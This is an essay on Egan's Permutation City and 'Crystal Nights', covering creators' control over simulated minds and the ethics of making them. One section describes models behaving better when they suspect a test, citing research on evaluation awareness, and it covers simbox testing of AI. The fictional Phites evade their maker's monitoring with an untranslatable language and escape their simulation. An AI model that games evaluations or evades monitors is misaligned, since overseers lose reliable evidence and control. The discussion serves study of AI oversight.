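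The Lambertians also hardly looked at the visitors. Repetto says that if they had noticed anything odd about Mouthpiece, they would want to understand it eventually, but would receive and judge the message first. They therefore judged the theory without considering who had brought it.

Lambertians usually count distance in a theory's favor, because a theory that arrives from far off has already survived in its messengers' memories. Durham hopes Mouthpiece will benefit from this, since it obviously isn't a local team. Giving it that credit would have been a mistake, because a machine programmed in Elysium can carry a bad theory any distance without forgetting it. Still, the Lambertians should have looked more closely at a swarm of machines accompanied by four giants before calling its message absurd.

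While they argue in the meadow, Maria asks Durham whether forcing the Elysians' history on the Lambertians isn't like insisting that the original Durham was just a lunatic, and that any better explanation he found for his own life had to be wrong. Durham takes a while to answer, and then talks about saving Elysium. Her comparison is a good debating point, but it helps the Lambertians less than she intends. Durham's doctors had hospital records and a simple diagnosis, while he needed a new theory of reality, so by Lambertian standards the doctors had much the better theory.

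The Lambertians were justified in doubting the endless universe and in not believing in creators on the evidence of a single message, but not in treating the creators' existence as disproved.

### The God Who Makes No Difference

Some ideas of a creator are immune to all of these arguments. In chapter 7 Maria learns that her mother, Francesca, is dying and doesn't want a Copy. Maria blames the Church of the God Who Makes No Difference, which Francesca has joined. It teaches that God is the reason everything is exactly as it is, and therefore makes no difference to anything. The Church has no position on Copies or, according to Maria, on anything else. She complains that it has only given the laws of physics a new name, chosen for its old associations. Francesca cheerfully admits that the doctrine is a tautology, and says a tautology is a better basis for a religion than fantasy.

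By Bayes's rule, no evidence can change the odds that this God exists, because every possible observation is equally likely whether or not it does. Egan clearly sides with Maria. In a January 1993 interview with the Australian magazine *Eidolon*, excerpted in Internet Infidels' *Greg Egan*, he said that once believers have modernised Christianity until even a personal God is gone, "there's not much point pretending that there's anything religious left." He is kinder to believers in the chapter, though. Francesca knows that her urge to pray comes from evolution and culture, but says it helps her face death anyway. Maria has no good answer to that, and on the train home she decides that her mother's real reason must be money.

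By the time Durham lands on Planet Lambert, he has become something like the Church's God. He can pull up grass, as any visitor could, but he can't suspend any physical law. Unlike the Church's claim, though, his still has content, because it specifies who fixed the contents of the cloud and when. The Lambertians could in principle find evidence about that.

Egan went further in another *Eidolon* interview, in July 1994, where he made the remark Farnell quotes about a creator being logically impossible. A rereading published by Reactor also interprets the ending as a denial that a deity is possible, and describes it as an early part of a "passionately engaged one-sided argument against God" that continues in *Teranesia*, "Oceanic" and "Oracle".

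The remark is true of only one kind of creator. If every pattern already exists in the dust, nobody can bring a world into existence, so a God who does that is impossible. But somebody can still choose a set of rules, type in a starting state and watch what follows, as Maria and Durham did. The Lambertians also know nothing of the dust theory, so its consequences can't be their reason for rejecting their creators' account. Readers have to decide how much a proof is worth when it starts from a theory that Egan himself doesn't take very seriously.

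### "Non Serviam"

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had already imagined simulated people arguing about their maker, and his characters are more careful than the Lambertians. "Non Serviam" (Latin for "I will not serve") appeared in *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971), a collection of reviews of books that don't exist. It reviews a book by a Professor Dobb, who creates conscious beings called personoids in a mathematical world inside a computer. They can't detect him, and he listens to their debates without replying.

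The personoids don't know whether anyone made them, and one of them argues that the answer shouldn't affect how they live. An all-powerful maker could have proved to them that he exists. If he left them guessing, he can't fairly punish those who guess wrong, or claim love and gratitude from people who can't know he is there. They conclude that they owe him nothing and serve only themselves. Dobb, who created them, agrees that he has no claim on them. He also admits that the university will eventually stop paying for the electricity that keeps their world running.

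This argument works whether or not Dobb exists, so it is much safer than the Lambertians' conclusion. The Lambertians could have similarly told the Elysians that they had no use for the theory and would carry on with their own. Instead, they drew a conclusion about the nature of another universe after watching a single dance about it.

### Ordinary truths in a made world

On the view that the Australian philosopher David Chalmers defends in *Reality+* (2022), the Lambertians need not be wrong about most things, including the grass they hover over, even if the Elysians' account is true. He thinks that if we discovered our own world was a simulation, we should conclude that tables still exist and are made of atoms, and that atoms are made of bits, much as people once learned that tables are mostly empty space. On his view, physics describes how things are structured and how they affect one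 another, and a thorough simulation has that structure.

Planet Lambert suits his argument. Its inhabitants have never lived anywhere else, so their words for food, flying and the sun have always referred to things in the Autoverse. When they say a molecule contains a certain kind of atom, they are right, because a stable pattern of cells behaves exactly as that atom should. Their beliefs about mites and population cycles are also true. Bostrom reaches a similar practical conclusion by a different argument. He says people who suspect they are simulated should keep studying the world in the usual way, since its observed behaviour is their best guide to how its makers set it up.

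But Chalmers's argument doesn't show that all the Lambertians' beliefs are true. If the Elysians' history is correct, the Lambertians are wrong about the age of their solar system and wrong that hot space produced the cloud. They would also be wrong to call their field equations the deepest laws if a simpler rule for cells underlies them. An engineer or a herder would never notice these mistakes, but they matter a great deal to a species that had spent decades trying to find out where it came from.

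### Testing without the creators' word

The Lambertians' strongest claim to respect is their epistemic independence, meaning that they can test ideas by methods that work whether or not their creators are honest. Their sense of what makes a good theory evolved without any Elysian designing it.

Simulated beings can't assume that no one has tampered with their minds. Bostrom points out that whoever runs a simulation could edit the brain of anyone who noticed a flaw. Maria had a similar worry about Durham when she woke in Elysium. The Elysians can no longer interfere with the Lambertians this way, so a successful dance on the planet is evidence free of Elysian influence.

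People can rely on testimony and still think independently. They learn most of what they know from others, and they stay independent by being able to check some of it and by noticing who has been reliable. The Lambertians are very good at checking theories but have little practice judging witnesses, perhaps because no Lambertian could spread a false theory very far. This left them at an unnecessary disadvantage in understanding their own planet's history, since the visitors had records of it and the Lambertians could only infer it.

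The Lambertians' methods also have a weakness they couldn't have known about. With his partial models of their brains, Repetto could in principle keep adjusting a message to fit those brains until they accepted it, whether or not it was true. Durham's plan to find a way round their objection to infinity comes close to this. The account he wants them to accept is largely true, but the same technique would work for a false one.

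## What control did the creators have, and how was it lost?

By the time the Elysians landed on Planet Lambert, persuasion was almost the only control they had left. They lost some of their other powers because of the novel's peculiar physics, and some for reasons that would apply to anyone who runs a world full of minds. The last column of the table distinguishes these two kinds of loss. An "ordinary simulation" here means a program on a computer that someone outside the simulation owns and can switch off.

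| Power | Did the Elysians use it? | What happened | Could an ordinary simulation go wrong this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the rules and the seed | Yes, before the launch | Intelligent life evolved, but its science took a course Durham hadn't expected | Yes |
| Watching | Yes, throughout | The data kept coming, but the Elysians misjudged what it meant | Yes |
| Setting the clock speed | Yes | They could still speed the planet up, but not slow it past a certain point | Only through a fault |
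| Pausing | Durham tried | The software ignored him | Only through a fault |
| Editing the contents | Yes, on a lifeless copy; Durham tried again on the inhabited planet | It failed inside the Autoverse but still worked at the border | Only through a fault |
| Withholding information | Yes, until the expedition | The Lambertians suspected nothing; Durham broke the ban himself | Yes |
| Being believed | They tried once | The Lambertians refused | Yes |

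### Slowing, pausing and editing

The clock mattered because the Lambertians could keep thinking while the Elysians argued. On average since the launch, about 430,000 years have passed on the planet for each year in Elysium. At that rate, the hour Durham expects to spend assembling the expedition would give the Lambertians nearly fifty years, and their twenty-year search for something simpler beneath the atoms would take 25 minutes of Elysian time. In chapter 26, Repetto tells Maria that the scholars have slowed the planet right down to keep up with events, so control over the clock must have worked until fairly recently.

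Once the lower limit appears, Durham can only run the planet faster, which would make his problem worse by giving the Lambertians more time to find a rival theory.

Durham has official authority to set the planet's speed and to freeze it for a while if the scholars need to catch up. When the freeze fails, he doubts that a bug in the control software would first appear after seven thousand years. He suspects the processors that run the software, or the rules beneath them. The official commands all pass through one hub, so he builds a second route through Maria's territory and tries again. The processors on the planet's side pass his test messages round a loop without a mistake, but don't stop when he orders them to. This rules out Maria's hope that something had merely gone wrong at the hub, but Durham still can't tell whether the processors or the rules have changed.

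Editing fails just as selectively, since the software at the border still obeys him.

The creators of an ordinary simulation couldn't lose control of it for the reason Durham gives. They could lose control because of a bug, or because they lost access to the machine or forgot how it works. But the inhabitants couldn't override an instruction to the processor by holding a theory, because they have no part in deciding whether the machine computes their next moment. Durham's off switch fails only if the more coherent of two worlds prevails, and the dust theory doesn't establish that. Anyone who takes these scenes as a warning that software might refuse to be paused needs another argument.

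### Predicting, watching and keeping quiet

The creators' other losses of control can be explained without strange physics. Durham got the rules he wanted, but the Lambertians didn't need a creator to explain their world. Maria had even less influence. A few of her biochemical tricks survived three billion years of evolution, but nothing in her design determined what the Lambertians would find convincing.

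The Elysians could predict some of the Autoverse's development. Several hundred thousand Lambertian years before the expedition, they correctly identified the Lambertians as the species most likely to give rise to a civilisation, though they didn't know what the Lambertians would believe.

In chapter 24, Peer remarks that the Autoverse is deterministic, so every Lambertian in a copy of it would do exactly what the original did, up to the moment of contact. The Elysians could therefore have landed on a copy of the planet, delivered their message and seen the answer before risking it on the original. Peer assumes that somebody must have worked out how the Lambertians would react, but the Elysians rehearsed the landing of their spaceship in detail and did not rehearse the conversation.

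Repetto's scruples explain part of this. He thinks it would be "grossly unethical" to model whole Lambertian brains just to test his theories, and a copied planet would be full of them. So the Elysians could not get a reliable forecast with a clear conscience. Any creator whose creatures are conscious and too complicated to predict by a shortcut would face the same problem, because a simplified model may leave out whatever determines the outcome, and an exact one would create another set of conscious beings.

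The creators could watch the Lambertians almost to the end. Maria wrote the first version of the spy software, and generations of scholars improved it until it could record the whole planet, down to its molecules. But the records were useful only for questions that somebody had thought to ask, and nobody had used them to find out what Lambertians do with a theory that leads to infinity.

The ban on contact also worked for as long as the Elysians kept to it. But any founder who disliked how the Town Meeting managed the planet was free to copy the entire Autoverse and do as they liked with the copy, so the meeting could protect only one version of Planet Lambert from contact. Peer thinks the politicians among the founders enjoyed the debate so much because keeping the ban without provoking their opponents into making a private copy was a good way to show off their influence.

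In the end Durham breaks the ban on the original planet. He also keeps the failed controls secret from nearly everyone. He refuses to warn the six other founders who own territory next to the Autoverse, partly because three of them would immediately investigate and stop him. The other three are hermits he can't reach. Maria protests that the more people know, the more likely it is that somebody will find a solution. Durham replies that their knowing might make things worse. On his theory this could be true, but the secrecy also means that four people decide for hundreds of thousands, and nobody outside the group can suggest alternatives, such as reading up on infinity first.

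### "Crystal Nights"

Fourteen years later, Egan (2008) wrote *Crystal Nights*, about a creator whose controls keep working. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, owns a processor far faster than anything his rivals have. He wants to evolve conscious artificial intelligence (AI) on it because he believes that whoever does so first will rule everybody else. Julie Dehghani, the researcher he most wants to hire, refuses on moral grounds. She also warns him that his plan to breed creatures that are both brilliant and grateful to him may involve "a bit of a trade-off."

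Cliff goes ahead with Lucien Crace, a specialist in evolving programs. Their creatures, the Phites, look like crabs and live in a simulated world called Sapphire. A Phite's body consists of beads that other Phites can see and rearrange, so Phites can copy useful organs from one another, and parents build their young by hand. Cliff breeds them selectively, keeping the populations he likes and erasing the rest, once as many as ten million Phites. He also rewinds history when a choice turns out badly. To force them to develop language, he blights their crops and offers new food that they can get only by planning and cooperating. Several groups starve before one begins to talk.

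Then Cliff finds the word "grief" in an index of the Phites' conversations, decides that they are conscious, and abolishes death. His control starts to weaken because he can no longer shape them by choosing which of them survive. He also stops them having children, since immortals who bred would fill the machine. He turns to censorship instead, freezing Sapphire for eighteen months while his staff write software, nicknamed the Thought Police, that helps spread the ideas he approves of and hinders others, such as poems mourning the lost children.

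The Thought Police are too successful in encouraging the Phites to redesign their own brains, and the improved Phites invent a language that Cliff's software can't translate. He freezes the world again and hires a dozen more linguists, who make no progress in six months. His rivals are catching up, so he restarts Sapphire anyway. The Thought Police persuade some Phites to stay unimproved and the others to keep them informed, so that Cliff can listen to the simplified version of what they are told.

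Cliff also recruits an informer, a Phite whom the software names Primo. Primo has built a computer and joked to his friends that one might contain a whole world. Cliff visits him in a Phite body, makes the rain start and stop, and turns a cooking pot into sand, a flower, fire and a water jug. Primo believes him immediately, a reception Durham would have welcomed, but this helps Cliff little. Primo asks whether Cliff stopped the children, and why he didn't stop time until he had a bigger computer. He calls Cliff "ill-prepared for the task you set yourself". Cliff demands to know how Primo can refuse the person who gave him life, and the scene ends without an answer.

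The last stage takes one day. On their moon, the Phites find controls Cliff has left for them, which operate a real laboratory in his basement. He wants them to learn the physics of his world, build themselves a larger home and then make him immortal too. He forbids his staff to slow Sapphire down, although at full speed the Phites think millions of times faster than people. At a million times human speed, a ten-second lift ride gives them almost four months, and a twelve-hour day gives them nearly 1,400 years. They have about a thousand times as many atomic physicists as the six Cliff has following their work. By the evening they have gone from simple chemistry to physics beyond our own. They create a small universe and leave for it, taking the computers that run them. Cliff is in the lift, on his way down to watch, and the blast burns sixty per cent of his body.

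### Two ways to lose a world

Cliff could have frozen Sapphire at any time up to that last evening, and freezing it had already worked twice. He stopped using the power because he thought he was in a race, and each thing he did to go faster made the Phites harder to follow. He is a more useful warning than Durham for anybody with a real computer because, although the Phites' escape depends on invented physics, the events that lead up to it don't. A person could lose track of a fast program, or come to rely on a simplified summary of what it was doing.

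Cliff also gave the Phites their reason to leave. They wanted children, and he made mastering the outside world the only way to have them. He meant this to make the Phites useful to him. But once they could reach that world, they didn't need him for the rest of the plan, and he had done nothing to make them want to include him.

He lies in hospital convinced that Primo betrayed him, but Egan leaves open whether Primo did. Primo never promised anything in the scene we see, and Lucien says he had trouble understanding the specialists he was supposed to report on. Primo may have passed on everything he understood, and Cliff may have asked too much of one informer.

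A reviewer quoted in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), a round-up of opinions on the story, mentions *Frankenstein* and is pleased that the creatures "find a third way and forge their own destiny". The Phites neither serve their maker nor hunt him down, and nothing suggests that they meant to hurt him. They may not have known that anybody was in the lift.

The Lambertians become free of Elysium by explaining their world without it. They never look for a way out, because they don't think there is anywhere else to be. The Phites, by contrast, escape because they learn that an outside world exists. If they had believed that Sapphire was all there was, as the Lambertians believe of their own world, they would have had nowhere to go. Cliff needed them to know about his world so that they could be of use to him there.

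Durham thinks that being believed would be enough to hold his universe together. Cliff wants more than belief, and although Primo believes him within minutes, he finds that he still has to ask for obedience.

### Test worlds for AI

Egan himself has connected the Autoverse with AI. In his 2007 answers to readers, he warned that people might soon seriously try to evolve AI in their computers, though his concern there was the cruelty of it, not the loss of control.

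A proposal by Jacob Cannell, who writes on the forum LessWrong, has more to do with control. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he suggests testing AI systems in simulated worlds whose inhabitants don't know they are simulated. A "simbox" is a simulation used as a sandbox (a sealed test area), and LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Cannell expects deep learning, the method behind most recent AI progress, to produce AI with general, human-like abilities soon. He thinks its designers can borrow and improve on whatever makes human brains capable of empathy and altruism. They would measure how well each design does in the simulated worlds, change it and try again, as engineers do with other technologies.

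This partly resembles Cliff's project, since both men hope to produce well-disposed minds through repeated trials in an artificial world. But Cliff wanted gratitude towards himself, which he could hardly test for without revealing that he existed. Concern for others is easier to test in secret, because the inhabitants of a simbox can be kind or cruel to one another without ever hearing of the people outside. Their ignorance also improves the test, since someone who knew about the examiners might behave well only to please them.

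*Blog post review* (2022), a sympathetic response, considers the proposal potentially important for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Its main complaint is that Cannell put the most relevant ideas near the end of a long discussion, where many readers probably never reached them. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, a reader argues that an AI's keepers shouldn't count on limited hardware to hold it back, because an AI that programs much better than people do might fit far more intelligence into the same computer. The reader recommends deliberately limiting what a model can do and how fast it learns, so that it stays within the test environment, whereas Cliff did the opposite in both respects.

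The Phites also illustrate the difficulty of moving an AI out of a simbox. A company that has tested an AI there will presumably want to use it outside, and the AI will then have to learn that its whole world was a test. Its behavior in the simbox doesn't show how it will react to this news. It might go on caring about others, or it might reconsider everything it learned there, including its makers' claim to its cooperation. Soon after Primo came to believe Cliff, he began asking what Cliff had done to the Phites and whether Cliff could have prevented the deaths of Primo's parents. Testers could rehearse the revelation in a second simulation, but the AI would eventually have to learn that this was also a test, and they wouldn't know how it would react to that.

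In the Town Hall debate, Elaine Sanderson anticipates a related problem. She says that once the Lambertians begin to suspect that someone is listening to everything they say about their makers, staying hidden would be dishonest. Her concern is what the Elysians would owe the Lambertians. A tester has another reason to care, because the inhabitants' behaviour stops being good evidence as soon as they guess who is watching.

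### Models that suspect a test

Cannell's idea requires minds that grow up knowing nothing about us. Today's language models learn from human writing, including plenty about AI and how people test it, so their testers can't assume the same ignorance.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues asked models whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or real use. The score was how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models and people both did better on transcripts of an AI carrying out a task in several steps than on ordinary chats.

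Those models were answering a direct question, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The AI company Anthropic has also measured how often models raise the suspicion unprompted. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model said that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from one set of automated checks. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity linked to such suspicions, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This is the more worrying result, because it suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on the suspicion. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 added that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had seen early versions voice such suspicions so often that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

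The resemblance to Planet Lambert is limited. The Lambertians deny a true claim about their makers, while a model that suspects it is being tested is often right. The Elysians announce themselves but can't convince the Lambertians that they exist, whereas testers want a model to behave as if they weren't there and can't be sure that it does. The Lambertians also have nothing to gain from their opinion, since they aren't trying to pass a test.

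The comparison fits better when a model makes the opposite mistake and takes a real situation for a test. Its users could truthfully tell it that the results will affect real people, and it might reasonably answer that a tester would say the same. The users would then be in a position like Durham's in the meadow, telling the truth with no easy way to prove it.

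## Was it wrong to let the Lambertians evolve, and what were they owed?

The Elysians argued about when to speak to the Lambertians. Egan came to think that nobody should have let them evolve in the first place. In his 2007 answers to readers, he named his "uncritical treatment" of the idea as what he most regretted about the novel. He had thought it through properly only some years after publication, and had decided that anyone who really did this "would have to be utterly morally bankrupt". His argument has three steps:

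1. Evolution gets from micro-organisms to intelligent life by way of an enormous number of sentient creatures, meaning creatures that can feel.
2. Those creatures suffer, struggle and die along the way.
3. Nobody has the right to inflict that on them.

The second step needs some defence, because natural selection requires only that some creatures leave more descendants than others, which can happen without pain. But pain helps an animal avoid injury, so selection will probably favour it once nervous systems make it possible. Many animals also produce far more young than can survive. If a population stays level and each pair lays 100 eggs, on average 98 of the young die without breeding. A creator could reduce the harm by intervening, as Cliff does in "Crystal Nights" when he abolishes death, but the Elysians only watched.

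Egan speaks of "billions" of sentient creatures, which is probably far too few. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion sentient animals are alive at any time, that each lives for one year, and that this continues for 100 million years, about a thirtieth of the planet's history. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁷ lives, nearly a million times the number of humans ever born. At the average speed at which the Elysians ran the planet, this would take about 230 years of their time, with some 14 million animals dying every second. If only one life in a million was so bad that it would have been better never to start it, there were still 100 billion such lives. The inputs are invented, but even large errors in them would not help Durham much.

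### Lives worth living

A defender of Durham could accept all this and reply that most of the lives were good. The Lambertians eat well and spend their time on problems that absorb them. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, set out the main ways of thinking about what people might owe to artificial life. On a simple utilitarian view, pleasure and suffering go into one total, so enough happy creatures could outweigh the unhappy ones. On a rights-based view, some ways of treating an individual are wrong however much good they do for others, so the Lambertians' contentment does not make up for the suffering of a hatchling that starved a hundred million years earlier. Egan's remark about having no right to inflict suffering seems to fit the rights-based view.

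Still, Egan can't mean that it is always wrong to create a being that will suffer, since every child suffers at some point. The philosopher David Benatar does accept roughly that conclusion, arguing in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm and that people should stop having children. Anyone who disagrees with Benatar but agrees with Egan has to explain how Durham differs from a parent.

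Unlike Durham, parents usually have good reason to think that their child will have a decent life, and they stay to help. Durham could foresee that a great many animals would die young, and he planned not to intervene. If a couple had 100 children knowing that 98 would starve, and intended only to observe them, they would get no credit for the two who did well.

### Creatures who would not otherwise exist

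A more puzzling defence is that Durham harmed nobody, because the creatures would not have existed without him. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this kind of case famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child and, because she is so young, gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child and given it a better start. The child she has can't complain that waiting would have been better for it, because it would never have been born. As long as its life is worth living, it is hard to say whom she has wronged. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

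The problem is especially awkward on Planet Lambert, where almost any early change would have replaced every later creature. Suppose Durham had somehow ordered a gentler world without parasites. The animals that parasites tormented would never have existed, and other animals would have lived instead. So if an animal's life was worth living, Durham's choice of world didn't make it worse off.

This leaves out the creatures whose lives were not worth living, and there were 100 billion of them in the example above. Parfit also didn't conclude that the girl's choice was as good as waiting, because he thought one outcome can be worse than another even when it is worse for nobody in particular. He proposed that when the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. He admitted that he had no satisfactory principle for cases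 where the numbers differ, such as Durham's. But the Elysians did have a gentler way to make new minds, since people like Repetto and Zemansky were born in Elysium without any long struggle for survival. Such children wouldn't have been the alien life Durham wanted his clients to discover, but that is a weak reason to accept a hundred million years of starving hatchlings.

Creators sometimes take the argument further and claim that a being who owes them its existence can't complain about anything they do to it. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *Our Moral Duties to Artificial Intelligences*, imagines a creator who runs a Heaven and a Hell and moves conscious AIs between them. One of them, Job, protests at being tortured. The creator answers that Job's pleasures in Heaven make his life worth living overall, and that perhaps nobody would have made him without the prospect of the torture chamber.

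Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, reject this idea, which they call the Objection from Existential Debt. They describe a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to run. Its owner stops paying for it so that he can buy a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare him with a couple who painlessly kill their nine-year-old to afford a boat. The child had eight happy years, and the couple would never have had him if they had known they must support him until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza think this is plainly monstrous, and that the robot's case is close to it. They are less sure about a steer that lives happily on a hillside and exists only because a rancher means to eat it. Many of the animals that lived before the Lambertians evolved were perhaps more like the steer.

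The boy, the robot and Job also differ from the child in Parfit's example, because all three already exist when somebody decides to harm them. Each would be better off if the creator behaved better, so the non-identity problem does not arise. Durham can use that problem to defend starting the planet, but not to defend anything he and the other Elysians did afterwards to creatures who were already alive.

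Maria could offer a more radical defence. She comes to believe that the Lambertians would have assembled themselves from the dust whatever she did. If so, running the planet added no suffering to the world. But the dust theory excuses too much, because if every pattern that contains an observer exists anyway, a murderer could say that the victim lives on somewhere else. Egan doubts the theory, so he can consistently blame a creator whom Maria's reasoning would excuse.

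### Nature's example

Egan argues that what our own ancestors suffered as they evolved "doesn't give us the right" to inflict such suffering on anyone else, even though most people are glad that evolution led to us. Nature didn't choose to cause that suffering, so nobody can blame it or take it as a precedent, just as an earthquake that kills a thousand people doesn't entitle an engineer to do the same.

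Being glad to exist doesn't commit anyone to approving of the cause, either. Many people exist because a war drove their grandparents from home and they met as a result. They can be happy to be alive and still think that starting another war would be a crime, even though it would lead to other happy grandchildren.

Durham is more like a God who could have prevented the suffering and didn't. Religious thinkers trying to explain why a good God might allow animals to suffer have often appealed to purposes that humans can't understand. Durham can't give that answer, because his purposes are known. He wanted some very rich people to have interesting neighbours, and later he wanted proof that he was right.

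### Could the Lambertians feel anything?

All of this assumes that the Lambertians can suffer. The novel's narrator says that each one is conscious, but a visitor to their planet would have to judge from the evidence. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, offer a way to judge without first settling what consciousness is. They call a being behaviourally sophisticated if it can pursue complex goals and can communicate and cooperate in complex ways. They assume that such beings have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand separate times in the observable universe. If humans were the only conscious ones, or almost the only ones, we would be inexplicably lucky, as if the Earth were at the exact centre of the universe. So they think we should presume that sophisticated aliens are conscious unless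 we find a particular reason for doubt, such as discovering that they are solid wood inside.

The Lambertians do well by this standard. They have herds, messengers and a collective physics, and each has an elaborate nervous system.

Schwitzgebel and Pober don't extend the same presumption to what they call consciousness mimics. A mimic resembles something else because of how an audience will react to the resemblance. A person who says "hello" normally intends to greet someone, but a toy says it when a child switches it on only because a designer knew how children would respond. Schwitzgebel and Pober consider large language models a far more complicated case of mimicry, because the models' initial training rewards them purely for matching human text. If people had written different things about the same world, the models would answer differently. A model might still have feelings, but we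 can't infer that from its talk of feelings the way we could with a person.

By the same test, the Lambertians are not mimics, because they would dance just as they do even if people on Earth had behaved quite differently. Maria designed a bacterium, and no part of the design copied human behaviour or aimed to impress anyone. The novel does contain mimics, such as the city's artificial pedestrians, which look like people so that residents will feel they live among a crowd. Mouthpiece is a better example, because its swarm of robots dances so that Lambertians will read the dance as one of their own. A real Lambertian team can keep up only a dance whose theory it accepts, but Mouthpiece can keep up any pattern, so a steady dance is no evidence that the robots understand it.

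That removes one reason for doubt, but Schwitzgebel and Pober are writing about aliens in our own universe. In workshop material on the same arguments, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say only that "the present arguments do not apply" to AI that isn't built on mimicry. A sceptic can therefore accept the contrast and still insist that being simulated is the important difference. The philosopher John Searle, whom Schwitzgebel and Pober quote, observed that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to "leave us all wet". *Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* (2024) argues, partly on grounds of simplicity, that no algorithm gives rise to consciousness. On this view, the claim that one does is the more complicated hypothesis, so whoever makes it has to supply the evidence.

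Simplicity seems a weak ground for this, because someone who says that brains produce consciousness but a system organised in the same way never could has added an exception that also needs explaining. Searle's storm is harder to answer. A simulated storm doesn't wet anybody outside the computer, but a simulated calculation does give the right answer, and nobody knows which of the two consciousness is more like. The Lambertians could be conscious if consciousness depends on how a system is organised, but perhaps not if it depends on what the system is physically made of. Pober and Schwitzgebel argue in a draft paper, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, that consciousness can arise in substantially different materials, because the universe probably contains many sophisticated species with different chemistries and some of them are probably conscious. This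 supports consciousness in aliens better than in software, since an alien with a different chemistry is still a physical animal, while a Lambertian is a pattern in a machine.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that we believe other people are conscious because of how they behave and interact with us, so consistency requires us to say the same of a machine that nobody could tell from a person. This argument would be little help to the Lambertians, whom nobody could mistake for people. It also overlooks that each of us knows one human mind from the inside and that other people have brains of the same kind and origin, which is a good reason to treat humans differently.

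Within the novel, though, the Elysians had no excuse for this doubt, because they are simulations themselves. If no simulation is conscious, Part Two has no conscious characters, and if Maria's Copy knows that she is conscious, she knows that software can be. She might still have wondered about the Lambertians, but their thoughts have a more detailed physical basis than hers. Durham, on Earth, was less certain that software could be conscious than an Elysian would be. But even someone 99 per cent sure that no simulation could feel anything would have been taking a one in a hundred chance of causing suffering on the scale described earlier.

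The Lambertians may not suffer much even if they are conscious. Maria found no sign of grief among them and nothing that clearly corresponded to human pain. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel discuss Chalmers's example of a "Spock" with rich experiences and excellent reasoning but no pleasure or pain. They think such a being would arguably have some moral standing. So killing a Lambertian for convenience could be wrong even if it felt nothing unpleasant, because it has plans and knows it can die.

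Egan's argument is about suffering, so it would be weaker if every species on the planet were as free of suffering as the Lambertians seem to be. But they are one species among many, and Maria's observations don't show what their ancestors felt. Her observations are also poor evidence about suffering in an unfamiliar form. She warned herself against describing Lambertian minds in human terms, and that warning applies equally to concluding that they don't suffer just because they show no human kind of suffering.

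### What a creator owes

Once the Lambertians exist, the question is what the Elysians should do for them. Chopra (2015), in *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial Intelligences*, thinks that the makers' relation to artificial beings complicates the simple answer that we owe them whatever we owe any other conscious, intelligent creature. Schwitzgebel and Garza go further and argue that creators owe their creatures more than they owe strangers, because they are responsible for the creatures' existence and usually for much of what the creatures are like. They compare somebody who runs a simulated world most closely to a god, with a god's obligations, which probably include making sure that the inhabitants don't suffer needlessly.

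The second reason is weak here, since nobody designed the Lambertians' character. The first is as strong as it could be, and Witkowski and Schwitzgebel add another. Artificial creatures, like children and unlike most friends or employees, never agreed to be vulnerable to the people who look after them. For seven thousand years the Elysians ran the machine that they believed the Lambertians' continued existence depended on.

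MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) is sceptical about drawing duties from parenthood. It points out that parents favoured their children out of a deep, hormonal impulse long before anyone had moral theories, and still do. A similar impulse makes us kind to things that look like us, so robots would need expressive faces and only four limbs to get special treatment. This is probably true about our feelings, and it implies that we would feel less kindness towards the Lambertians, who look like shiny black insects. But an impulse with a messy origin can still lead people to do what they ought to do for other reasons, just as parents ought to feed their child even if they feel nothing for it.

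If the Elysians had such duties, they neglected them. Many Lambertians still die young from disease or predators, and the Elysians watched without interfering. Durham couldn't edit the inhabited planet when he tried, so perhaps nobody could ever have cured a sick Lambertian, but nothing in the novel suggests that anyone had tried. In the planet's earlier ages, the Elysians could have argued that removing a predator would change evolution and prevent the Lambertians from ever appearing, but that argument no longer applied once the Lambertians existed.

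The best argument for leaving the Lambertians alone is that they were running their own lives. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, hold that people who create beings with human-like standing should give them self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than their makers'. The Lambertians had that freedom in full, though they got it through neglect. Their creators could have helped them without taking it away. The Lambertians had already worked out how to prevent swings in their population, so they evidently preferred to avoid famine, and a creator who quietly removed a disease would have been helping them get something they wanted.

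Knowing what they wanted would take more care than that. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, argues that debates about such creatures focus too much on whether they are conscious and neglect their bodies, which shape their options, preferences and values. A Lambertian has no use for a house, but it can do theoretical work only as part of a dancing team, so scattering the teams would damage each member's ability to think, even if every body were unharmed. A well-meaning Elysian who moved individual Lambertians to safe, separate enclosures might do them serious harm.

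### Pausing the planet

Freezing the planet, as Durham first tried to do, is less drastic than it sounds, because a Lambertian whose world stops for a century and then restarts loses nothing it could notice. Its thought continues, as a Copy's does after Operation Butterfly has taken its processors for a while. Slowing the planet is equally harmless from the inside. If a pause gave the Elysians time to study and discuss their problem, it could be the most considerate thing to do.

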